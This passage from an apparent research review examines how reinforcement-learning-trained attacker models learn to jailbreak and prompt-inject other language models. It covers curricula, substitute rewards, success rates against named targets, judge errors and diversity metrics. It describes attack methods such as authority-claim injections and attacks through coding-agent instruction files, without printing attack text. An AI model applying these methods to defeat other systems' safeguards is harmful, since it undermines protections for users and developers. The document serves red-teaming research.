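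Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, disagree that memorization is the main cause. They argue that weak training signals work when the model is already good at the task, which they measure by the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. On one set of logic problems that Qwen2.5-7B showed no sign of having memorized but could often solve, training with random rewards raised accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6%. On harder puzzles, random rewards raised accuracy from 1.5% to only 10.2%, while correct rewards raised it to 42.6%. They report that training on one example usually helps with that type of task, but brings wider benefits mainly where the model is already strong.

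*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) supports the original claim. In its experiments, training on a single mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one, which also gives some support for task variety.

The one-example result is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' finding that more problem types help. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of questions mostly within mathematics, where their model was already capable, while Zeng and colleagues increased the number of problem types and tested on new types. A pretrained model may need very few examples of each type and still benefit from more types.

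### Selecting a strategy or learning one

The agents in CoinRun and Procgen started with no knowledge of the games, whereas an attacker model already has a great deal of knowledge about persuasion, software and probably published jailbreaks. Training may therefore select among strategies the model already has, which should require fewer attack goals than teaching it new ones.

Suppose the attacker has $K$ strategies and training picks the one with the highest average success on $N$ goals, drawn independently from some source. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every strategy's average on those goals is within

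$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its average over the whole source. With 100 strategies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 415 goals are enough to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 10 percentage points. With 10,000 strategies, the number rises only to about 645. If the best strategy is at least 60 points ahead of the others, fewer than 50 goals will identify it, even with this cautious estimate.

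The calculation applies only to new goals from the same source, and 500 paraphrases of one goal do not count as 500 independent draws. A developer could not use it to predict how well a strategy selected on file-leak goals would change a target's style.

Some evidence suggests that attackers do select. Much of the transfer that Li, Chowdhury and colleagues found came from the real conversations in the first stage of training, before their attacker had any harmful goals. Reinforcement learning also tends to narrow what a model writes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model produced less varied output than the base model, averaged over 15 tasks, and that the loss of variety depended on the type of reward.

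The Slingshot results are harder to classify. An untrained attacker almost never succeeded on the held-out tasks, so training may have made a rare strategy common or combined familiar parts into a new one. Wu and colleagues' measure can be used to check this by giving the untrained attacker hundreds of attempts at each goal. If it succeeds at least once on most goals, a small training set may be enough to make those successes frequent. If it never succeeds on a whole kind of goal, adding more goals of that kind gives training no better attempts to reinforce, because failed attempts all earn the same reward.

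Games also have no equivalent of an attack template, which an attacker can often reuse by pasting in a new goal. A new CoinRun level requires a new sequence of moves, so an agent can't succeed by making a small change to an old one. Where a template works, an attacker needs far fewer goals than the thousands of levels needed in CoinRun.

### When the target changes

CoinRun agents faced new levels, but the rules of the game stayed the same. A new target is more like a new game, because it can respond differently to the same attack. RL-Hammer's results fit this comparison. The version trained against GPT-4o succeeded against that model in nearly all new cases but rarely succeeded against GPT-5-mini. Training it on more cases against GPT-4o would probably have added little.

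A target can also change in response to attacks. Wallace and colleagues train the target to resist the attacks that the attacker has found, so an attacker that has settled on one good strategy after training on a few goals may have to start again. The studies of CoinRun, mathematics and puzzles don't address this problem, because their tasks don't become harder once a model has solved them.

A small set of goals could be more useful if the target also learns during training. When the target learns to resist one strategy, the same goal becomes a new task for the attacker, so ten goals against a target that changes twenty times could provide as much variety as a much longer list against a fixed target. The benefit depends on what the target learns. If it learns only to recognize certain wording, the attacker can paraphrase its old attack without having to find another strategy.

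## Whether easier goals help an attacker learn harder ones

An attacker learns nothing from a goal as long as every attempt at it fails. This sparse-reward problem is worst for the goals that developers have trained the target hardest to refuse, which are often the ones they most want to test. Training on many goals might help, because a few will probably be easy enough for the attacker to succeed at early, and what it learns from those could help it with the rest.

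Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give a formula for how often an attacker has something to learn from. Under GRPO, a group of attempts is informative only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, a group of $K$ attempts is informative with probability

$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K.$$

With groups of 64, about 6% of groups are informative when the chance of success is 0.1%, and about 96% are when it is 5%. If the chance is one in 100,000, an attacker that trains on 400 groups will most likely get no successes.

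An attack that works 5% of the time gives the attacker about fifteen times as many informative groups as one that works 0.1% of the time. Training on easier goals therefore only has to raise the attacker's success rate on the hard goal from almost nothing to a few percent, after which the attacker can learn from the hard goal itself.

### What has to carry over

Suppose an attacker starts with success rates of 20%, 1% and 0.01% on three goals. With groups of 64, practically every group is informative for the 20% goal, about half are for the 1% goal, and fewer than one in a hundred are for the 0.01% goal. The attacker improves on the easiest goal straight away. If that also raises its success rate on the middle goal to 10%, and practice on the middle goal then raises its rate on the hardest to 1%, the attacker can learn all three without anyone putting them in order. Huang, Wen and colleagues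 (2026) call this an implicit curriculum in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*.

It works only if practice on one goal helps with another. To a first approximation, a small training step on an easy goal $e$ changes the success rate on a hard goal $h$ by

$$\Delta J_h \approx \eta\, \nabla J_e \cdot \nabla J_h.$$

Here $J_g$ is the attacker's success rate on goal $g$, the gradient $\nabla J_g$ is the change to the attacker's weights that raises this rate fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. Training on the easy goal helps the attacker learn the hard one if their gradients point in similar directions, has no effect if the gradients are at right angles, and hurts if they oppose each other.

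*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) shows that the choice of easy problems matters a great deal. The researchers gave a small language model a star-shaped network and asked for the path from the center to the end of one branch. The model never solved networks with ten branches of ten nodes, and four reinforcement learning methods failed to teach it to, including three with added features meant to help when successes are rare. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of networks with five branches of five nodes, ordinary training taught the model to solve the large ones too. A model trained only on the smaller networks solved about 65% of the large ones, so the method it had learned carried over.

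Training on even easier networks did not help. With only two branches to search, the model learned to look at two branches and then answer. With branches only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in one step. Both habits earned full reward on the easy half of the training set and none on the hard half. But when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four sizes, the model learned the hard version as well. This supports using a long and varied list of goals when a developer can't tell in advance which easy ones will help, though the evidence comes from one kind of puzzle and one model.

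An easy attack goal can teach an attacker habits that don't help with harder ones. Padmakumar and colleagues' malware attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script because the detector accepted any code. Such requests would get no reward on a goal with a stricter judge.

Huang and colleagues offer a theory of when the implicit curriculum works. They analyse a very small transformer that must carry out a chain of steps and is rewarded only for the right final result. It already knows each step and only has to learn to combine them. Progress on one level of difficulty starts progress on the next if the chains at the next level are not much longer. When the gaps in length are large, performance plateaus for a long time before it suddenly improves. They found the same pattern when they trained a model to multiply numbers of different lengths.

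In both cases a harder problem needs more of the same skill. That may be true of some attack goals, such as getting increasingly detailed answers to one request. It is less plausible for a set of goals that includes both leaking files and imitating a pirate.

Slingshot is direct evidence that what an attacker learns on easier tasks can help it with harder ones. Nellessen and Kachman report that training cut the expected number of attempts to a first success from 52.3 to 1.3 on the held-out tasks that Slingshot solved, which were harder than its training tasks. But many of the tasks were rewordings of one another, so the easy and hard ones may have needed much the same attack.

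### A natural curriculum and a substitute reward

In *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents*, Transluce researchers Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt (2025) trained a single attacker on 48 prohibited requests together, all for instructions on making weapons, explosives or illegal drugs. They suggested that related goals of varying difficulty form a natural curriculum, in which the easier requests prepare the attacker for the harder ones.

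They also used a substitute reward, the propensity bound, which Chowdhury and other colleagues had introduced earlier that year. It lets an attacker learn from a target that still refuses everything. The training program makes or prompts a second version of the target that gives the prohibited answer more readily. This version answers the attack, and the program then calculates how likely the original target would have been to write the same answer. The reward for an attack $x$ and the compliant version's answer $y$ is

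$$\log \frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + \lambda\, S(x,y).$$

The judge's score $S$ is zero for a perfect answer and negative for anything worse, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The original target writes the answer with probability $p_M$, and the more compliant version of the target writes it with probability $q$.

Suppose the compliant version writes a perfect answer with probability $e^{-10}$, while the original would write it with probability $e^{-50}$. The reward is −40. If a better attack raises the original's probability to $e^{-30}$, the reward rises to −20. The original would still almost never write this answer, but the attacker gets a higher reward for the attack that came closer.

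The name comes from an inequality. Averaged over the compliant version's answers, the reward is never greater than

$$\log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_M}\big[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\big].$$

When imperfect answers score far below zero, this is roughly the logarithm of the original target's chance of giving a perfect answer. Raising the reward therefore raises a lower limit on that chance. The limit can be loose, because if the compliant version words its answers in a way the original never would, the reward stays low even for an attack that works. Chowdhury and colleagues' later version also samples an answer from the original target and uses the larger of the two rewards, minus a small correction. Calculating the reward requires the target's output probabilities, which a developer has for its own models but an outsider often doesn't.

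### Eight goals compared with one

In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took the same list of requests, left one out, and randomly split the other 47 into 8 training goals and 39 held-out goals. The attacker was a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, and the targets were two open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model ticked every item on a strict checklist.

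They compared three kinds of training. Direct training uses the original target throughout, and a second kind uses the propensity bound. The third, their own method, is a curriculum that starts with a version of the target that rarely refuses and moves through four intermediate versions to the original. The attacker advances on a goal when its average reward for that goal reaches 60 out of 100, so it can face different versions for different goals. The table shows the success rate per attempt on the held-out goals, averaged over three runs.

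| Target | Direct training | Curriculum of targets | Propensity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 44.2% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 54.3% | 62.8% |

Direct training did about as well as the curriculum against gpt-oss-120b. Many of the requests already worked on this model before reinforcement learning, so the eight training goals probably included some easy ones, which a natural curriculum needs. Against Gemma, two of the three direct runs had almost no success, and nearly all of the 7.0% came from the third. A mix of goals evidently helps only if the attacker can achieve some of them against the given target.

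Burzyński and colleagues also trained four attackers for each target, each on a single goal. This table shows the range of average success rates across the four goals.

| Target | Direct training | Curriculum of targets | Propensity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 0% | 0.4% to 50% | 0% to 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 0% | 0.3% to 34% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% to 16% | 26% to 61% | at most 0.1% |

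The propensity bound was the best method with eight goals but nearly useless with one, perhaps partly because the attacker is itself a safety-trained model and often refuses to write attacks. In 40 of the 48 single-goal runs with the propensity bound, the attacker never stopped refusing, and all of those runs ended with no successes. It stopped refusing in every eight-goal run. The easier goals may therefore have taught the attacker to stop refusing, which helps with every goal, before they taught it anything about the target.

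This can't be the whole explanation. Burzyński and colleagues retrained on one of the failed goals, starting from an attacker they had already trained not to refuse. Only one of three runs had any success, in 7.8% of attempts. In three other runs, they increased the group size from 64 attempts to 256 to match the number of attempts per step in the eight-goal runs. All three failed, including one that also matched the eight-goal runs in total attempts. They did not try both changes together.

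The two experiments used different kinds of goal, so they don't show that training on eight goals is better than training on one. Burzyński and colleagues chose the single goals because a lightly prepared attacker had failed at each one in about 5,100 attempts, while they drew the eight training goals at random. Direct training on one goal can work very well when the goal is easier. The team also tried direct training against gpt-oss-120b on the four goals it had picked as hard for Gemma. The attacker reached success rates of 86% to 91% on three of them and failed on the fourth.

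The propensity bound reached at most 0.1% on those four goals, so difficulty alone does not explain why it fails with one goal. This is the study's best sign that additional goals help, but it is not conclusive, because the attackers in direct training had already learned not to refuse and those using the propensity bound had not. The propensity bound is also sensitive to its settings. Burzyński and colleagues report 17 combinations of settings on another single goal, of which one succeeded in 19.9% of attempts, another in 0.8% and the rest in none. Some progress also goes uncounted under the strict checklist. On six of the eight single goals the researchers tried against gpt-oss-120b, more than half of the attempts drew an answer that met at least one of the six content requirements.

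The aim of all 47 goals is to obtain the same kind of instructions, so an attacker could reuse one template and change only the name of the substance. The held-out results show that eight goals can be enough within one domain, but they provide little evidence about goals in another domain.

### Making the target easier

An attacker can also get its early successes from easier targets rather than easier goals. Yin and colleagues tested this for prompt injection. They kept the goals the same and trained a small attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust commercial models, using PISmith at every stage. The final targets were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and the more robust Terra. The table shows the share of 560 test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

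| Training targets, in order | Success against Luna | Success against Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The attacker learned to beat GPT-4o-mini, but almost none of its attacks worked on Luna, so it had almost no successes to learn from when training moved to Luna. Training against GPT-5-nano prepared it for Luna but not for Terra. RL-Hammer, which trains on an undefended model and the final target together, had no success against Luna or Terra. A target can be so easy that the attacker learns nothing it can use later, as with the networks that had only two branches.

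Yin and colleagues recommend testing the current attacker against the possible next targets before each stage, without training it on them, and choosing the most robust target on which it sometimes succeeds. This test takes little compute and would also work for choosing goals.

Step size also mattered in Burzyński and colleagues' curriculum. With only one intermediate version of the target, all three attackers reached the original target and then failed against it. Four intermediate versions were enough, and nine did no better.

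Yin and colleagues trained an attacker only on tasks that involve GitHub. Against Terra, it succeeded in 58.3% of GitHub cases, 45.0% of cases about daily life and 31.7% of those about shopping. It also succeeded against six models it had never trained against, in 21.8% to 95.4% of cases, while an untrained attacker succeeded in at most 0.2%. Further training against one of the six, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, raised its success rate against that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. So a developer who already has a capable attacker may not need easy goals or easy targets to start training it against a new model.

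These results weaken the argument for using many goals because they form a natural curriculum. If easy goals help mainly by supplying early successes, a well-chosen sequence of targets can do the same for a single hard goal, as Burzyński and colleagues' curriculum did for all four hard goals against gpt-oss-120b. A developer without suitable intermediate targets would still need the easier goals.

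### When goals interfere with each other

Easy goals can also make hard ones more difficult to learn. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), Yu, Kumar and colleagues studied conflicting gradients, where a step that helps with one task makes the model worse at another. They proposed removing the part of each task's gradient that opposes another task's gradient.

*Ray Interference* (2019) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning. The parts of the model that tasks share receive conflicting feedback, and as the model improves at one task, it changes which attempts it learns from next. Together these effects can keep training on a plateau for a long time. The paper adds that such plateaus do not appear everywhere, perhaps because common training techniques happen to prevent them.

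*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in mathematics. A small Qwen model trained on a mix of 256 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts at each and 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. At first it made faster progress on the hard problems than when it trained on them alone, but then it levelled off and ended up solving fewer of them. Mixing in problems that it solved about 60% of the time was worse still.

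They then trained on just one hard problem and one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. They report in the main text that a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, but in a chart's caption that it slowed learning down. Either way, it did less harm than the unrelated problem. How closely the problems are related may explain why the smaller networks helped Prakash and Buvanesh's model, since networks of different sizes call for the same search, while two mathematics problems may have little in common. Requests from one domain are probably more like the networks, while a set that combines jailbreaks with many kinds of injections may be more like the mathematics problems.

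Even without any conflict, easy goals can dominate training. For a goal with success rate $p$, the gradient of the success rate is

$$\nabla J = p(1-p)\,\big(u_{\text{success}} - u_{\text{failure}}\big),$$

where the two $u$ terms are the average directions that make successful and failed attacks more likely. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 for a goal with a 30% success rate and about 0.001 for one with a 0.1% success rate. If the goals are otherwise similar, the easier one pulls on the attacker about 210 times as strongly.

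GRPO reduces this imbalance because it normalizes rewards within each goal. If it compared every attempt with one average for all goals, nearly every attempt at a hard goal would score below that average, and training would push the attacker away from whatever it tried. GRPO's extra weight on rare successes also lowers the ratio in the example from about 210 to about 58 with groups of 64.

Even with normalization, the easy goal still produces a much larger gradient. Normalization also doesn't change the gradient's direction, so conflicting goals still interfere with each other, and it can't help when every attempt in a group fails. Qu and colleagues subtracted each problem's own average and still saw interference, although the formula they give does not divide by the standard deviation.

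To address this, Qu and colleagues give the model the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem, and train it both with and without this help. The model then solved more of the hard problems unaided than it did after training on a mix of easy and hard problems. An attacker could get similar help from a suggested strategy, such as the disguises that Padmakumar and colleagues included in their training prompts.

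Goals that the attacker has mastered also waste attempts, because they no longer produce informative groups. Burzyński and colleagues' curriculum delays this by moving each mastered goal to a harder version of the target. In direct training, a developer could instead have the attacker attempt mastered goals less often and use the freed attempts on goals where it has only just begun to succeed.

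## How to tell a broad attacker from a narrow one

Most of the attackers described so far succeeded on goals they had not trained on, but some of those goals were similar to the training goals. Nellessen and Kachman's held-out tasks came from the same pool of reworded scenarios as their training tasks, while Padmakumar and colleagues trained on offensive speech and tested on software. A success rate on held-out goals is hard to interpret unless we know how those goals differ from the training goals.

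### Five kinds of held-out test

Suppose an attacker has trained on one goal, using text on a web page to make an assistant urge daily exercise. A developer could then change any of five things.

| What is new | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Make the assistant "recommend a workout every day" | The attacker does not depend on the exact text of the goal |
| Goal, in a known category | Make it urge the user to drink more water | The attacker can plant other unwanted advice |
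| Category | Make it delete a file | The attacker's skill is not limited to advice |
| Environment | Urge exercise through a calendar entry | The attacks do not depend on web pages |
| Target | Urge exercise through a different assistant | The attacks do not depend on one model's weaknesses |

A result for one kind of change supports predictions about further changes of that kind. Burzyński and colleagues made 256 attempts at each of 39 held-out goals, nearly 10,000 per attacker, which is enough for a precise estimate on similar requests. All 39 goals belong to one domain, so the attempts provide almost no information about other domains. A developer who wants to know how an attacker does on new categories needs to test it on several, and extra attempts within one category can't replace them.

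Failure is harder to interpret, because the target may be unable to do what the attacker wants. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a comparison of prompt-injection attackers, checks for this by giving the target each injected task as if the user had asked for it. If the target never completes a task in 50 tries, an attacker's failure on that task is not evidence that the attacker is narrow.

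Changing the environment can greatly change how often attacks succeed, even when the target model stays the same. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested hand-written injections on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 multi-step attempts succeeded while the models were using a web browser. When the same models worked as coding agents that load files of instructions, the best hand-written attacks succeeded in all 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. The attacks differed between the two settings, so the environment may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who had tested only the browser would have badly underestimated how vulnerable both models were as coding agents.

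Yin and colleagues' curriculum-trained attacker looks broad or narrow depending on the test. Damianakis and Psounis ran it on the AgentDojo benchmark against Qwen3.6-35B. Both the benchmark and the target were new to it, and it succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios. Against the same target on another benchmark, IPI Arena, it succeeded in 36.6%, although IPI Arena has stricter success criteria. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, it succeeded in only 5 of 97 AgentDojo scenarios, and a fixed template succeeded in 4. The attacker's skill transferred to new goals and, to some extent, to a new environment, but hardly at all to this more robust target.

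### Why a count of goals misleads

A set of a hundred goals may contain only a few that differ in any way that matters. One way to correct for this is to sort the goals into distinct kinds and calculate the effective number of goals, which is the exponential of the entropy of their distribution:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of goals that belong to kind $k$. If every kind is equally common, $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of kinds.

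A set of 100 goals might contain 90 paraphrases of one goal and 10 other goals that are all distinct. The paraphrased goal has a share of 0.9, and each of the others has a share of 0.01. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 10 × 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.555, and its exponential is about 1.7. By this measure, the set is less varied than one with two equally common goals, which has a value of 2. An attacker that can achieve only the paraphrased goal would succeed on 90% of the set.

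The effective number can leave out some of what an attacker could learn from a set. The ten rare goals together still get a tenth of the training attempts, which may be enough to learn from if the run is long. It is therefore best to report both the number of kinds (eleven) and the effective number (1.7).

The result also depends on what counts as a distinct kind of goal. Nine of Padmakumar and colleagues' fifteen training goals are forms of abusive language and three are sexual. If each group counts as one kind, the effective number is about 3.2 instead of 15. Three of their six held-out goals involve nonexistent software packages, in Python, Ruby and Rust. If those three count as one kind, the effective number of held-out goals is about 3.5.

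Duplicates are common in the standard collections of harmful requests. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined two of the most widely used, AdvBench and HarmBench, and counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to any other in the same collection passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were duplicates. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics questions. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at 0.85, though the matching mathematics sample had only 3.5%.

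We can't calculate the effective number of goals from these percentages alone. If 11% of AdvBench is unique, the effective number is about 2 when everything else belongs to one large group and about 280 when the rest consists of pairs. Two requests with different goals can also score as similar because they share a sentence pattern, such as asking for a step-by-step tutorial. Golchin and Wetter's printed examples repeat the same intent, but someone would have to sort the whole collection to find out how typical they are.

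Practitioners have noticed the same problem. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one red-teamer complained that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Another said that BeaverTails, a collection with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, mostly rewords the same action.

A collection with few duplicates can still neglect whole categories. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted ten earlier collections into 44 categories and found that fraud and breaking into computer systems were heavily over-represented, while self-harm and violations of privacy were rare. Golchin and Wetter, however, think that most safety datasets cover a good range of topics. SORRY-Bench's own collection has ten requests in each category, which gives an effective number of 44 if the categories are distinct, but *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, found that some of them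 overlap. The most similar pair was breaking into systems and writing malware, which are often steps in the same attack.

Newer collections can be uneven too. *SoSBench* (2025) has 3,000 requests, 500 from each of six scientific domains, but the types of risk are spread unevenly across the domains. Scores from a random tenth of the requests correlated at 0.997 with scores from the full set. Adding requests from the same sources evidently does little to change how models compare, as we would expect of an average, but it might still help to find a rare weakness.

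### Measuring variety in the attacks

A developer can also examine the attacks themselves. To compare strategies and not goals, Damianakis and Psounis replace the goal, and any names, addresses and account numbers in it, with placeholders. They then turn each attack into an embedding and calculate the Vendi score:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between attacks, divided by the number of attacks. When every pair of attacks is either identical or completely unrelated, the calculation is the same as for the effective number of goals. Otherwise, it counts partly different attacks as partly distinct.

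Their other measure is coverage, the share of techniques in a published taxonomy that appear in at least one successful attack. The taxonomy, PIAtlas, divides prompt injections into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques by how the attacker builds the text.

AutoPI is an attacker that needs no training. A language model writes one injection for each sub-technique in a taxonomy, then reworks the ones that fail. A second version skips the taxonomy and only reworks a fixed template. Damianakis and Psounis compared both versions with Yin and colleagues' attacker and with PIMiner, which collects a library of strategies in advance. The adaptive attackers had equal computing power for the success rates in the table, but some ran longer for the other columns. The last two columns use 98 successes per attacker, because coverage and the Vendi score tend to grow with the number of successes.

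| Attacker | Scenarios in which it succeeded | Techniques used successfully | Techniques in 98 successes | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 10.4% | 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 | 9.7 |
| Yin and colleagues' trained attacker | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 | 5.9 |
| AutoPI, reworking the template | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| AutoPI, using the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 | 9.7 |

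The fixed template succeeded in 98 scenarios using the same text each time, apart from the goal. The trained attacker had the highest success rate, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority, so it is broad across goals and fairly narrow in strategy. AutoPI's taxonomy search is narrower across goals but broader in strategy, with about half the trained attacker's success rate and ten more techniques.

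Embedding measures can change with the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings. With a second encoder, PIMiner had the highest Vendi score, 13.9, while the trained attacker and both versions of AutoPI scored between 10.6 and 11.8, so the trained attacker no longer looked unusually repetitive. Wen and colleagues found that attackers can also raise these scores by adding irrelevant text.

Coverage is harder to inflate with irrelevant text, but it depends on the taxonomy and on the labels. AutoPI searches with the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to score it, which gives it an advantage. They reduce this advantage by having Claude Opus 5.5 label each text without knowing which attacker wrote it or which sub-technique the attacker intended. A single labelling call identified sub-techniques with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87.

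Technique coverage gives an attack credit for every technique it mixes, even if only one made it work. In a sample of eight successes per attacker on IPI Arena, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques on average and AutoPI's taxonomy search 8.8, mainly because each PIMiner attack combined about five. Coverage also counts a technique that worked once the same as one that worked a hundred times. PIPETTE's coverage score uses a list of strategies drawn from the attacks themselves, which avoids a fixed taxonomy but makes it harder to compare attackers with different lists.

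A more direct test of an exploit is to take a successful attack, replace only its goal, and try it again. A developer who does this for many attacks and goals can see which exploits are broad. The target might have complied with some of the new goals anyway, so the developer should also try each goal without the attack.

An attacker can be broad even if its attacks transfer poorly, because it may write a different attack for each goal. Testing the attacker on held-out goals measures the breadth of its policy, whereas the transfer test measures the breadth of the exploits that the policy writes.

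### Judging errors that look like breadth

An attacker can appear to succeed on many goals because the judge counts failed attacks as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels of answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. On a balanced selection of these answers, four widely used judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. Another automated judge had already rated all the answers harmful, so the sample left out the easy refusals, and accuracy over all attempts would be higher. But the answers researchers count as successes have also passed a judge.

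The problem is worst for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts one harmless answer in a thousand, an attacker that makes 10,000 attempts at each goal will almost certainly record a success on every goal, even against a target that never misbehaves. The paper corrects for such errors by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its accepted answers that people also consider harmful. With a precision of 50%, a reported rate of 80% becomes 40%. Precision varies by attack, target and topic, so applying one correction to all goals could still hide differences in how well an attacker does on each.

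Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts check the judge used in *FUSE*, a framework for measuring models' dangerous capabilities. The judge ranked answers by harmfulness in roughly the same order as the experts did (rank correlation 0.63), but its scores averaged 18.4 points higher than theirs on a 100-point scale. The researchers therefore use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A judge like this could be adequate for comparing two attackers, but not for counting how many goals an attacker has achieved.

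Burzyński and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the judge by rescoring 1,024 attempts with five other models. Each model's verdicts matched the original judge's on between 77.7% and 89.6% of attempts. When the original judge scored the same attempts twice, its verdicts matched 92.9% of the time. The strictest model's usual reason for rejecting an answer was that the procedure in it was not real, so some of the successes may be convincing answers that would not work.

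Two judges that disagree on 22.3% of attempts can produce success rates up to 22.3 percentage points apart, which is more than the 16-point gap between the curriculum and the propensity bound on held-out goals against Gemma. Using the same judge for both methods helps only if the flawed answers it accepts are equally common under both.

The judge can also distort comparisons between targets. In Burzyński and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-120b was both the judge and one of the targets. All five other judges were stricter than gpt-oss-120b when grading its answers, while most were more lenient than it when grading Gemma's. An attacker might therefore appear to transfer better to gpt-oss-120b than it does.

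Some disagreements come from different definitions of success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail. Burzyński and colleagues required the content to be technically sound. An attacker could look broad by the first standard and narrow by the second. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions from attack success rates rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements of low validity.

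A detector may also measure something other than the stated goal. In Padmakumar and colleagues' single-goal experiments, one goal was to leak personal data through an image link. Many successes had a placeholder in place of the data, because the target had no personal data to leak. Another goal was to produce terminal control codes, and the detector accepted codes that only coloured text. Malware is hard to define, since a script that deletes files may be legitimate for one user and destructive for another. A high average over these goals would partly reflect how easy they are to satisfy without causing harm.

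*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several apparent successes for each goal, and offers a set of goals that judges assess more consistently. Using only those goals makes the results more reliable, but it could exclude whole kinds of goal, such as subtle propaganda, and make an attacker look broader than it is.

### The missing experiment

A small experiment could fill the gap in the red-team studies. A researcher would train copies of one attacker on 1, 4, 16 or 64 goals, with everything else the same. Each size above one would have two versions, a similar set of goals from a single category and a dissimilar set from many categories. Three runs of each of the seven conditions would make 21 runs. Burzyński and colleagues spent about $200 on each run with eight goals, so at that rate the training would cost about $4,200.

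Their single-goal runs cost only about $50, but here the single-goal attacker must have as much computing power as the others. If every run has 400 groups of attempts, a single goal gets all 400, while each of 64 goals gets about six. The researcher should test the attackers several times during training, because an attacker with 64 goals may still be improving when one with four has begun to overfit.

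All the attackers should be given the same two tests. The near test would use new goals from the category that supplied the similar sets. Each dissimilar set would also include at least one goal from that category. The far test would use goals from several categories that appear in none of the training sets. Prompt injections suit this design because there are many possible goals, and a program can often check whether the target took the specified action. Even SORRY-Bench, with 44 categories, has too few to give each of 64 goals a separate category.

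The sets should also be equally difficult. Otherwise, an attacker trained on a larger set might do better only because that set is more likely to include an easy goal that gets training started. An untrained attacker's success rate on each goal would be a reasonable guide to difficulty.

If attackers need many varied goals, success on the far test should keep rising as dissimilar goals are added, up to 64, while 64 similar goals should mainly improve results on the near test. If a few goals are enough, success on both tests should level off at one or four goals, and the similarity of the goals should matter little.

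If strategies and targets matter more than goal diversity, the attackers should use about the same few techniques in all seven conditions. To test this properly, the researcher would need an eighth condition with few goals and either several targets or a reward for new strategies. Its three runs would add about $600, or more if extra targets slow training. It would be good evidence that strategies and targets matter more if this condition increased coverage and transfer to new targets more than going from 4 to 64 goals does.

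With three runs per condition, a researcher can detect only large effects. In one of Burzyński and colleagues' single-goal experiments, runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 13% to 44%. If the standard deviation between runs is 15 percentage points, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 12 points, so a real gain of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Fitting a trend across all the set sizes would make better use of the data. The researcher should also draw new training goals for each run, so that a condition's result does not depend on one lucky choice of goals.

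## What a trained attacker's results say about worst-case vulnerability

Even an attacker that does well on every held-out test reveals only what that one attacker can do. A developer usually wants to know how badly the target could fail against the best attacker it might meet. Let $s(a,g)$ be the probability that attacker $a$ achieves goal $g$ at least once before it uses up a budget $b$ of attempts, computing power and access to the target. The worst-case vulnerability is then

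$$V(b) = \max_{g \in G}\; \max_{a \in A_b}\; s(a,g),$$

where $G$ contains every goal in scope and $A_b$ contains every attacker that could work within the budget, including people and models that nobody has trained yet.

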